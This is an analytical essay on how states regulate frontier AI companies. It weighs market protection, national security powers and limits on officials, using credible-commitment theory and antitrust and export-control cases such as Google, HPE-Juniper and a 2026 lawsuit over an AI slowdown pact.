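# Market protection, national security and limits on official power in the regulation of frontier AI companies

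## Three tasks of the state and why they conflict

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, develop AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Private investors fund the models, and commercial customers buy access to them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use them for planning and analysis. A government therefore polices the markets in which these companies sell, buys from them, and worries about who else might obtain their models.

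Governments have three tasks in regulating frontier AI companies. The first is to protect the market by keeping competition open, making contracts enforceable and sparing investors arbitrary losses. The second is to protect national security by preventing foreign powers and other attackers from acquiring, influencing or misusing important technology, and by securing the state's own access to it. The third is to restrain their own officials. Any workable law leaves officials some administrative discretion, which is the freedom to decide whom to act against, when and on what grounds, and somebody has to make sure they do not use it to reward friends or pursue grudges.

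In AI, market protection includes keeping chips and computing capacity open to newcomers. A new developer needs advanced chips and a lot of rented computing capacity, and if a few companies control both, they can decide who gets to compete. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies, warned in November 2025 that such control could distort AI development, according to MLex's *AI dominance, global antitrust gaps come under scrutiny in OECD papers* (2025).

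The Entity List is an example of how the state protects national security. The US Commerce Department uses it to name foreign parties that it considers a threat. Exporters need a licence to send these parties American technology that the export regulations cover, including advanced AI chips. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) describes the aim as keeping adversaries from acquiring technology that could go into advanced weapons.

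Restraining official power became a pressing issue in early 2026, when the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the limits the company set on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026), an opinion article in Built In, describes how a software company sees restrictions on use as ordinary product governance, while a defence ministry can see the same contract terms as a weakness in its own equipment. Either view may be sincere, so it matters what an official has to prove before excluding a supplier.

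The tasks conflict because one power often serves several purposes. An official who can stop a chip shipment overnight to block a smuggler can also use that power to punish a company because its chief executive annoyed a minister, and the paperwork may be the same in both cases.

### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to take

The political scientist Barry Weingast described this problem in general terms. A state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. A government too weak to seize a laboratory would also be unable to catch the people who break into it, so weakening the state does not solve the problem. Weingast (1995) argued in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that thriving markets need political institutions that bind the state to honour rights, as well as good economic rules.

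Weingast's answer was federalism, the division of authority between national and regional governments, which he credited with protecting markets in England and the United States. This answer applies poorly to frontier AI because export controls, foreign investment review and military procurement are national powers, and a company cannot escape them by moving from California to Texas.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked what makes a ruler's promise worth anything to the people who must risk money on it. They called such a promise a credible commitment, meaning that others believe it because breaking it would be difficult or would harm the ruler. The same rule is worth less to an investor if the ruler can rewrite it at will. The more likely a change is, the lower the expected return and the less people invest.

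A ruler has good reason to promise good behaviour before an investor commits money, but once the investor has spent it, the ruler can seize the asset and no longer needs the promise to attract the investment.

A ruler can earn trust by keeping his word until people expect him to, or by being bound by rules that prevent him from breaking it. North and Weingast found few rulers who had earned trust by good behaviour alone. Concern for his reputation restrains a ruler as long as he expects to need his lenders again. It can fail when he finds other lenders. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. It also fails in war, when a ruler who may not survive the year cares little about whether he can borrow the next.

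Both failures have counterparts in AI policy. A ministry with a second supplier loses less by breaking its promises to the first. An official who believes that a rival power is about to pull ahead will care less about what investors think in five years. So reputation restrains governments least when they turn to security powers, and legal limits have to restrain them instead.

North and Weingast drew their evidence from the English Crown's dealings with its lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then went years without interest and did not get their principal back until 1628.

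In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and changed the terms on which monarchs governed. The Crown now needed the assent of Parliament, which represented the people with the money, to alter a loan or raise a tax. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending. Judges now held their posts during good behaviour, so the king could no longer dismiss them at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, while prices rose by less than a quarter.

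King William came out of this stronger. In return for its new influence, Parliament put his finances in order, which let him fight a major war against France. This may be the most useful part of the story for AI policy, because it contradicts the common assumption that every limit on the executive makes the country less secure.

The limits held because the parties had reasons to keep to them. Parliament had already removed two kings, so a third had to take the threat of removal seriously, and he liked what he got in exchange for accepting them. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing. A limit is not self-enforcing if nobody is able or willing to punish violations.

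Historians have disputed how much 1688 changed. Gary Cox summarises the objections in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012): the most important reforms came earlier and gradually, and neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. Cox defends part of the original thesis by pointing to a different set of constitutional reforms. Spreading veto power among more bodies makes a broken promise less likely on average, but some states with a single veto holder have kept their promises and some with several have not. These objections concern how large the English effect was and when it occurred. They do not change the logic of the investor's problem, which a small calculation makes easier to see.

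### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a lab can build a model at a cost of 10. It earns 12 if all goes well, but only 4 if someone steals the model or the government arbitrarily blocks its sale. Theft and blocking never happen together.

| The state's security power | Chance of theft | Chance of an arbitrary block | Expected return | Does the lab invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 9.6 | No |
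| Unlimited | 5% | 25% | 9.6 | No |
| Limited | 5% | 5% | 11.2 | Yes |

With no security power, the lab has a 70 per cent chance of a return of 12 and a 30 per cent chance that theft reduces it to 4. The expected return is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6, which is less than the cost, so the lab does not build the model. Unlimited power cuts the risk of theft to 5 per cent but adds a 25 per cent risk of arbitrary blocking, so the expected return is still 9.6. Under limited power the two risks add up to 10 per cent, the expected return is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.2, and the lab builds the model.

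A lab loses the same amount whether it loses the model to a thief or the sale to an official, so only the combined risk matters. If that risk is p, the expected return is 12 − 8p, which exceeds the cost of 10 only if p is below 25 per cent.

The attractive result in the bottom row assumes that the limits do not weaken protection, so theft stays at 5 per cent. A security official could fairly dispute this, because written reasons and court hearings might slow officials down and let some thieves through. With arbitrary blocking at 5 per cent, theft could rise to just under 20 per cent before the lab refused to invest. The limits can therefore weaken security a fair amount without deterring investment, but they defeat their own purpose if theft rises beyond that point.

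The example leaves out several things. It counts only the lab's money, not the harm to victims if a stolen model might help a foreign army or a criminal gang. It has no justified blocks, although a government may have good reasons to stop a sale, and the lab would lose just as much. It has only one lab, so there is no competition. The lab also knows the odds, which no real investor does. If a government announces that the risk of arbitrary treatment is 5 per cent, the lab still has to believe it, which brings back the problem of credible commitment. Finally, the lab decides only once. After it has spent its 10, it will keep selling for whatever it can get, so the government is most tempted to rewrite the terms then.

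### Where competition helps security and where it does not

To protect markets, the state must keep companies competing with one another as well as protect investors from theft and seizure. The relation between competition and security is less simple than either trade hawks or antitrust enthusiasts tend to suggest. The fullest recent treatment is the OECD secretariat's background note *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026), which does not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD members.

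On this account, competition often supports security. When several firms can supply something important, buyers can switch if one fails. Competition also tends to produce more innovation than protection from rivals does, and it spreads new technology faster, because an unchallenged incumbent may delay changes that would hurt its existing business. In AI, a defence ministry that can choose among several developers is less exposed to the failure or refusal of any one of them.

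The three tasks begin to conflict in industries with high fixed costs, long development times and uncertain outcomes, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well. Large firms in such industries may be better able to raise money and absorb risk, so governments are drawn to national champions, which are domestic companies they favour or shield because they consider them important to national strength. The OECD secretariat distinguishes scale from concentration and argues that an industry can often have large firms and remain competitive. Where firms lack money, helping them with financing may work better than removing their competitors.

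That answer does not settle the question, as the secretariat concedes. Competition policy deals with how well a market performs, while security policy deals with who controls a capability and which country it is in. An open, highly competitive market can end with the best supplier in a hostile state, and that would not be a failure under competition law.

Security measures also directly affect competition. When governments banned the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from 5G telephone networks, they left operators with fewer suppliers to choose from. When the video app TikTok became unavailable, users moved towards Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, according to evidence in an American monopolisation case against Meta. A ban on a foreign company benefits its domestic rivals even if nobody intended it to, which gives those rivals an incentive to judge the company dangerous.

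The secretariat proposes a division of labour. A competition authority can judge a security concern if it can be expressed as an effect on the market, such as fewer suppliers, higher barriers to entry, dependence on one source or less innovation. If the concern rests on intelligence, geopolitics or an owner's nationality, the government or a specialised body accountable for political judgements should handle it. The secretariat admits that the boundary is hard to draw in practice, and warns that companies use security arguments strategically to defend mergers and exclusionary conduct, while governments may use them to hide a preference for domestic ownership.

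The OECD therefore describes the relation as a matter of "institutional design rather than a binary choice". Two exemptions from competition law in shipping illustrate good and bad design. Both had a respectable purpose, but the American one has tighter controls. It allows ocean carriers to coordinate capacity for military transport under an agreement that the Justice Department reviews, officials oversee and the government must periodically renew. Liner companies elsewhere long had a looser exemption, on the theory that regular sea transport required coordination. They persistently used it to coordinate prices, and the European Union eventually abolished it.

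Jurisdictions also differ in what they accept as a security interest. The European Union told the same OECD meeting that its courts interpret "public security" strictly. A member state must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and may not invoke security for purely economic ends. Israel took a broader view in 2015, when its government used a security and foreign-policy exemption to set competition law aside for offshore gas fields. The Israeli Supreme Court accepted reliable energy supply as a significant security interest, but said that the more a decision harms competition, the stronger the reasons for it must be. A government could probably use the same reasoning to describe domestic AI capacity as a security interest.

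BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, gave the meeting five reasons to keep security decisions apart from competition enforcement. The meaning of "security" can be stretched, especially in the phrase "economic security". Officials classify their reasoning. Intelligence and defence bodies work to different standards of evidence. Rivalry between states increases the number of reviews. And the word "security" carries so much political weight that few people are willing to challenge a decision justified by it. BIAC's members have an interest in quick and predictable merger approvals, so they have reason to favour limits. But the point about classification is hard to dismiss, because a company cannot rebut reasons it is not allowed to read.

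### Checks on officials, and why courts hold back

American law has a standard set of checks on officials, most of them in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains how they work. An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and a court can strike down any action that exceeds them. The agency must explain its decisions. Before it makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and take comments, so that those affected can object. The Constitution adds rights that hold even where a statute gives officials broad discretion, such as freedom of speech and due process (fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property).

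The best-known test is in the United States Code's *Scope of review* (2011), which directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. A judge applying this test asks whether the decision was reasonable and adequately explained, not whether it was the best choice, so an agency can pass with a policy that the judge thinks foolish. It should fail if it ignored the evidence or gave a reason that does not fit what it did.

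These checks are changing. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Bolinder (2026) welcomes this independence but wants courts to stay highly deferential when they review whether an agency's decision was arbitrary. Pierce (2026), in *Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, sees a risk that the Supreme Court will weaken agencies' duty to give reasons, because justices who stick closely to statutory text will find little in the 1946 Act to support so strong a duty.

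For AI companies, the duty to give reasons deserves the most attention, because it still constrains officials when a statute rules out little. Security statutes are worded so broadly that even judges who interpret them independently may find that they permit a great deal. Moloney expects courts to keep upholding the Commerce Department's expansive Entity List decisions even after *Loper Bright*, though she finds that the listings often lack transparency and that review is limited.

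The 1946 Act also has large gaps. It covers only final agency action, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have refused to review press releases and negotiating positions. If an official gets a company to comply by threatening it over the telephone, there may be nothing for a court to review. The President does not count as an agency. If an agency withdraws a policy after a company sues, the court may drop the case as moot. A company that wins under the Act can get the decision set aside but cannot collect damages, even for customers it lost in the meantime.

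Courts also give weight to the government's own judgement, a practice known as judicial deference, and they usually defer most on national security. They do so partly because the Constitution gives the executive the main responsibility for defence, as McPherson (2026) explains in *The Limits of Deference*. McCord (2025), in *Deference to the Executive*, also traces the practice to the executive's better access to intelligence and its large staffs of career professionals, who test each assessment before it reaches the President. Judges lack these resources, so they are badly placed to second-guess the executive's assessments.

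Officials often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about security clearances, as proof that the president has broad power over national security. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that they read too much into it. The case began as a question about what Congress had intended, and on his reading the extent of the president's authority still depends on what Congress has enacted. If Fisher is right, Congress can reduce the courts' deference to the president by passing a narrower law.

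Courts themselves have cautioned that deference gives the executive an incentive to label decisions as security matters when it would rather not defend them, McPherson reports. McCord goes further, arguing that the time for the traditional level of deference is over because it depended on a professional process that a president can bypass. By 2025, some lower courts had reached a similar position in disputes over sending the National Guard into American cities. They applied the deferential standard and still ruled against the President, and one judge called his assessment "simply untethered to the facts", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

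Supreme Court precedents differ on whether courts should accept the government's stated reasons. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court deferred to the President's security rationale for restricting entry from certain countries. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a census case, it refused to accept a reason that officials had contrived. An analysis in Just Security proposes to reconcile the two cases by having courts defer to genuine operational assessments, but stop deferring when the record contradicts the stated rationale and the government is using a security power to punish.

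This line is sensible and fits the reasons for deference. Access to better intelligence helps an official judge whether a foreign agency has penetrated a company, but it has no bearing on whether he acted because the company criticised him. A judge can learn a lot about that from the dates on a few emails. The hard cases will be those in which the official is responding to a real but modest risk and also has a grudge, and the government controls most of the record.

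Secrecy is a weaker objection to review than it first appears, because American courts already handle classified material in criminal trials under a statute Congress passed for the purpose. Contributors to the journal Lawfare argue from experience that officials prepare better decisions when they expect a judge to read their reasoning, and that long delays usually come from a failure to decide. These insiders' experience is not a controlled comparison, but their argument is consistent with the English example, in which limits left the government more capable.

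Disputes over AI companies differ in their statutes, their politics and the countries involved. To compare them, it helps to put the same questions to each:

- Who decided? A competition authority, a security agency and a president have different expertise and answer to different people.
- Under what standard? "A serious threat to a fundamental interest" rules some things out, while "national security" on its own may rule out almost nothing.
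- Against whom? A rule for every developer above some threshold is harder to turn into a punishment than an order that names one company.
- With what reasons? It matters whether officials wrote them down at the time, whether the company could read them, and whether they fit the measure.
- With what review? A right to sue is worth little if the court must accept the government's account, or if judgment comes after the customers have gone.

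## Antitrust law and the case for national champions

In 1981 the US Defense Department asked the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, argued that the armed forces relied on AT&T's single network and that a break-up would endanger military communications. The Justice Department continued the case, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The split took effect two years later.

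The military kept its communications after the breakup. The settlement required the new local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, so a court order gave the government the coordination that a monopoly had provided. MCI, Sprint and other rivals took customers from AT&T, whose share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s.

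Supporters of national champions can point out that AT&T's former equipment business, Lucent, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and that the United States now has no large supplier of mobile network equipment to compete with China's Huawei. But Lucent made expensive mistakes of its own after the break-up, so the antitrust case was at most partly responsible for this loss.

An earlier case against AT&T ended in 1956 with a milder settlement. The company stayed whole, as the Defense Department had wanted, but had to license its patents free of charge. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) writes that this opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent. It also emerged that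 AT&T had invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of hurting its existing business.

### Google's search monopoly

Four decades after Weinberger, Google made a similar argument. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share search data with rivals. Google replied that these remedies would hold back American AI in a race with China and harm national security. It also warned that Americans' search queries might end up with foreign companies.

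The warning about search queries is easier to address because it concerns a particular measure, which a court can adjust. The Justice Department's proposal already allowed only rivals that posed no risk to national security to receive the data. The claim about the race with China is harder to address because it would count against almost any remedy for almost any large American technology company.

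The Justice Department did retreat on AI, for a different reason. In November 2024 it had proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including one worth billions of dollars in Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments. A competition authority can weigh an objection like Anthropic's without special security expertise, because the objection concerns who will be able to compete.

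In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Judge Mehta let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, but barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, Chrome or its AI app Gemini. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. In December he limited default deals to one year.

Generative AI shaped Judge Mehta's reasoning. No witness at the 2023 trial had described it as a near-term threat to Google's search engine, but by the remedies hearing in spring 2025 it had become a central subject. Mehta concluded that the new AI companies had more money and better technology to challenge Google than any traditional search company had had in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This made him reluctant to order a break-up. He also saw a danger that Google would use its dominance in search to win the market for AI assistants, so he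 included Gemini in the ban on exclusive deals.

He conceded that judges are not good at predicting the future, and his remedy depends on a prediction. His restraint will look wise if chatbots take users away from Google's search engine, but if Google comes to dominate chatbots as well, he will have left a monopolist with the money to extend its monopoly. He reached this mild result on ordinary antitrust grounds, without needing to decide whether Google was too important to national security to face a harsher remedy.

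Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. It says it won by competing on the merits, which "never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google and the Justice Department agreed to ask for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

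Google also avoided a break-up in a separate case about its advertising tools. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order the sale of its advertising subsidiaries, although she had found that it broke the law. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found violations and left Google with the means it used to commit them. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. His complaint still counts against the argument that America's technology champions need protection from antitrust law, because the courts were already reluctant to break up Google.

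### A security argument in a merger case

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper Networks make equipment for business networks. Neither is a frontier AI company, but their merger produced an unusually detailed record of how a company can use a security argument to get around an antitrust authority. The record is public because a group of states went to court to obtain it. Judge Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets it out in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

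HPE agreed to buy Juniper for $14 billion in January 2024. A year later the Justice Department sued to stop the purchase. HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, and together with the market leader, Cisco, they had more than 70 per cent of the market.

The department's case relied partly on a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. If two companies with shares of a and b per cent merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which is 2ab. Juniper had about 10.7 per cent of the North American market, and the government's expert put the merged company's American share at 26.7 per cent, which leaves about 16 per cent for HPE. With those shares, the index rises by about 2 × 16 × 10.7, or 342. The expert calculated a rise of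 343, to 3,874. Under its guidelines, the government presumes that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100, to a total above 1,800.

Those guidelines do not bind the courts. Under a 1963 Supreme Court precedent, courts presume a merger is illegal when the merged company would have at least 30 per cent of the market, and HPE and Juniper together would have had less. The Justice Department had a respectable case but might still have lost.

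The department's Antitrust Division told HPE it would have to sell a substantial wireless business. HPE refused and took its security argument outside the division. In May 2025 its chief operating officer and a lobbyist met the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official. The Justice Department later told reporters that the deal would help counter Huawei. At a meeting on 5 June, Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division, disagreed with HPE's claim that consolidation and national champions would advance national security.

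HPE then appealed to Slater's superiors, complaining that her division was not taking the security benefits seriously. The two sides settled on 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a product line aimed mostly at smaller businesses, and to license some of Juniper's AI software for managing networks. An expert for the states put Instant On's share of the relevant market at 0.1 per cent. Within weeks the department fired two of Slater's deputies. The department said the reason was insubordination, but one of the deputies, Roger Alford, said it was their objections to the settlement. Slater left in February 2026.

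Congress passed the Tunney Act for this kind of situation in 1974, after the Nixon administration settled a merger case amid accusations that the company had offered to help pay for the Republican convention. Under the Act, a court must find that an antitrust settlement serves the public interest before it takes effect as a judgment, and the companies must disclose their contacts with officials. HPE had not disclosed its talks with the CIA and the Pentagon. It argued that the talks were not about the settlement, but Judge Pitts ruled that it should have disclosed them. He also found that the Justice Department had failed to tell the public about alternatives it had considered.

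Judge Pitts approved the settlement in August 2026, although he had earlier suggested that the sales were so small that they might serve to "create the appearance" of a remedy, according to *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete* (Cooney, 2026). A judge who rejects a settlement cannot make the government go to trial. The department could drop the case, and the merger would then stand with no conditions. Compared with that, even a weak remedy served the public interest. Judge Pitts accepted that the merger might reduce competition but said that he had no power to prevent it. The states can still bring their own case.

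A Justice Department official called the dispute with the states over the HPE-Juniper settlement a "politically motivated charade" and noted that no customer had objected to the settlement, according to MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026). Some legal experts wonder whether the Tunney Act has become a dead letter, as Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports.

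Nobody outside the government can say how much the security argument mattered, because the risk of losing at trial was real and HPE had also hired well-connected lobbyists. But HPE never had to prove that the merger would make the United States safer. Judge Pitts looked at competition, as the Act required, and the record contained no evidence about other effects on the public apart from the states' concerns about backroom dealing. It is a problem that a security argument serious enough to involve the CIA was made so informally that a judge had almost nothing to review.

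### Is bigger safer?

AI companies publicly make the same argument that HPE made in private. In a 2024 newspaper article, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal interpret such statements as part of a wider argument that the United States must rely on its leading companies to beat China, and that regulation or antitrust enforcement would make it lose.

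The case for national champions is partly right. Few companies have the enormous amounts of computing power, data and money that the most advanced models need, and Chinese companies can also count on support from their government. Corrigan favours stronger competition policy but accepts that the American lead would almost certainly shrink if the large incumbents declined. He also cites research finding that some competition pushes companies to innovate, but too much leaves them without the profits to pay for research.

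A break-up could also destroy some of the benefits of size. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, which keeps its development costs down. Splitting those businesses might let in new competitors but make each model more expensive to build. The engineers and data centres would remain after a break-up, as Corrigan points out, but the separate companies could take years to work as well as the old one did.

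The strongest reply is that a government with only one supplier depends on that supplier, which can raise prices, demand concessions or refuse to serve. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces. It is strange for a private citizen to be able to make that decision, whether or not it was right. A government that shields its champion from competition in the name of security may give the champion a veto over security policy.

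Dependence is dangerous even if the supplier is loyal. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. The disruption was widespread because too many organisations used the same product. Corrigan also cites Pentagon leaders, who have complained for years that mergers among defence contractors weakened their bargaining power and left them with suppliers that lagged behind commercial technology.

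Corrigan also cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised American developers in early 2025, as a warning about complacency, but this example is less convincing. The United States already had several labs competing hard, and most of them had taken the same approach of using ever more computing power. Corrigan himself says that American trade controls forced DeepSeek to find a more efficient method, so scarcity seems to explain its success better than competition does.

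Counting labs can also exaggerate how many independent suppliers a government has. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the world market for cloud computing in early 2024, and many AI developers rent from them. If one of the three fails or refuses service, several labs may lose computing power at once. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore want cloud providers to be required to serve all customers on equal terms. The government could also bar providers from owning model developers, as it once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Sitaraman and Pascal also want the state to build and run some AI systems itself, so that it could do without a contractor if it had to.

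Having more labs does increase the security risk, since each company with a frontier model is another target for thieves. That risk is a reason to impose security standards on all of them, but a poor reason to let one buy the others. Given the OECD secretariat's distinction between scale and concentration, the case for scale does little to justify exempting large companies from antitrust law.

### China's case against Nvidia

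States can also use antitrust law against each other. In December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China's market regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved that deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia continue to supply Chinese customers on fair terms.

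American export law then forbade Nvidia to sell its best chips to China, so obeying it could mean breaking a promise to the Chinese government. In September 2025, during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the antitrust law and the 2020 conditions. It did not say how. Nvidia said that it obeyed the law. Under Chinese law, a fine could reach 10 per cent of a year's sales.

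A company as dominant as Nvidia raises ordinary competition concerns, and authorities outside China have looked into it too. The Chinese case is suspicious because of its timing and lack of reasons. Regulators who believe a company is harming customers do not normally drop the case in exchange for lower tariffs, but in November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

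The American government is in a poor position to complain about another government punishing a foreign company under antitrust law for reasons of state if it spares a domestic one for reasons of state. The two acts are different, but companies learn from both that political contacts matter more than market shares. Investors cannot put much trust in merger decisions if either government may reopen an approved merger, or approve one with little scrutiny, when relations with the other change.

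### Could rival labs agree to slow down?

Some people who worry about AI safety want a narrower exemption from competition than the one proposed for large companies on security grounds. They would like competing labs to agree to develop their models more slowly, so that no lab has to choose between caution and falling behind.

The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including plain agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the companies' intentions. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models looks a lot like a limit on output. The companies could reply that it concerns the safety of a new technology and should be judged under the rule of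 reason.

Labs might lose even under the fuller inquiry. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Companies may defend an agreement by arguing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided that question. The argument that racing makes labs careless is close to the one the engineers made. A lab would do better to argue that common safety standards make customers more willing to buy AI products, although that argument supports a shared test better than a shared delay.

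Sharing safety information is much less risky. In 2014 the two national antitrust authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Labs could make a similar case for telling one another about stolen credentials, ways of defeating safeguards or dangerous behaviour in tests. Discussing prices or release dates at the same meeting would create antitrust risk. A warning that a model has become dangerously capable may also reveal when it will be ready for sale, so lawyers would need to decide in advance what engineers can discuss.

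Companies can also jointly ask the government to slow everyone down by law, so that they would not need a private agreement to do it. American courts protect such lobbying even if the resulting law would reduce competition.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defence, offers an option between a private pact and a new law. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The Attorney General must then find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. A company that relies on the defence must prove that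 it acted within the agreement.

One of these agreements is the military shipping arrangement that the OECD secretariat praised for its controls. Another let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the Covid pandemic. In both cases, the government wanted an industry to supply more. In a slowdown, it would want companies to supply less, at least for a time, and officials would have to explain how this helps national defence. They could plausibly do so if the models might help attackers or escape their developers' control, but opponents could easily object that the statute is usually meant to increase supply.

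The issue reached a court in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They claim that the agreement will make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

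The plaintiffs oppose a private bargain among the largest competitors, but they accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer also argues on safety grounds that AI could escape human control if powerful companies decide how safe it should be through self-serving agreements.

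Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, and that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that both statements are now in the lawsuit, which relies on what the companies said in public.

Those statements can support either side. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he knew an agreement might be illegal, but also that he did not think the companies had made one yet. Altman's remark helps the plaintiffs if he meant that OpenAI would coordinate without permission, but not if he meant that it would slow down alone. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar behaviour is not enough, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2007 case against the successors of AT&T's local telephone companies.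 Four leaders of rival companies praising the same idea on the same day is stronger evidence of an agreement than silence would be, but their praise did not commit them to anything in particular.

Later that month AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with the President. Signing it does not in itself protect a company from an antitrust suit. The section 708 defence requires officials to follow the steps that Congress laid down, including the Attorney General's finding. Labs may find this procedure slow, but it also protects them. If a waiver depends only on an administration's goodwill, that administration or the next can withdraw it and treat the cooperation as a conspiracy.

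## AI chip exports and the government's financial interest

The US Commerce Department can stop a shipment of chips with a letter, which the company has little chance of overturning, whereas an antitrust authority usually has to persuade a court before it can stop a company. Since August 2025 the government has also wanted a share of the proceeds when it allows certain chips to be sold to China, which gives it a financial interest in sales that it should judge on security grounds.

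### How the export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The President does this mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods, software and technology by their technical features. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau reviews each application under a stated policy, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial that is close to a ban.

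The controls also cover some goods made outside the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, but American law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain foreign goods made with American technology or in factories that depend on it. The controls apply inside the United States too. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

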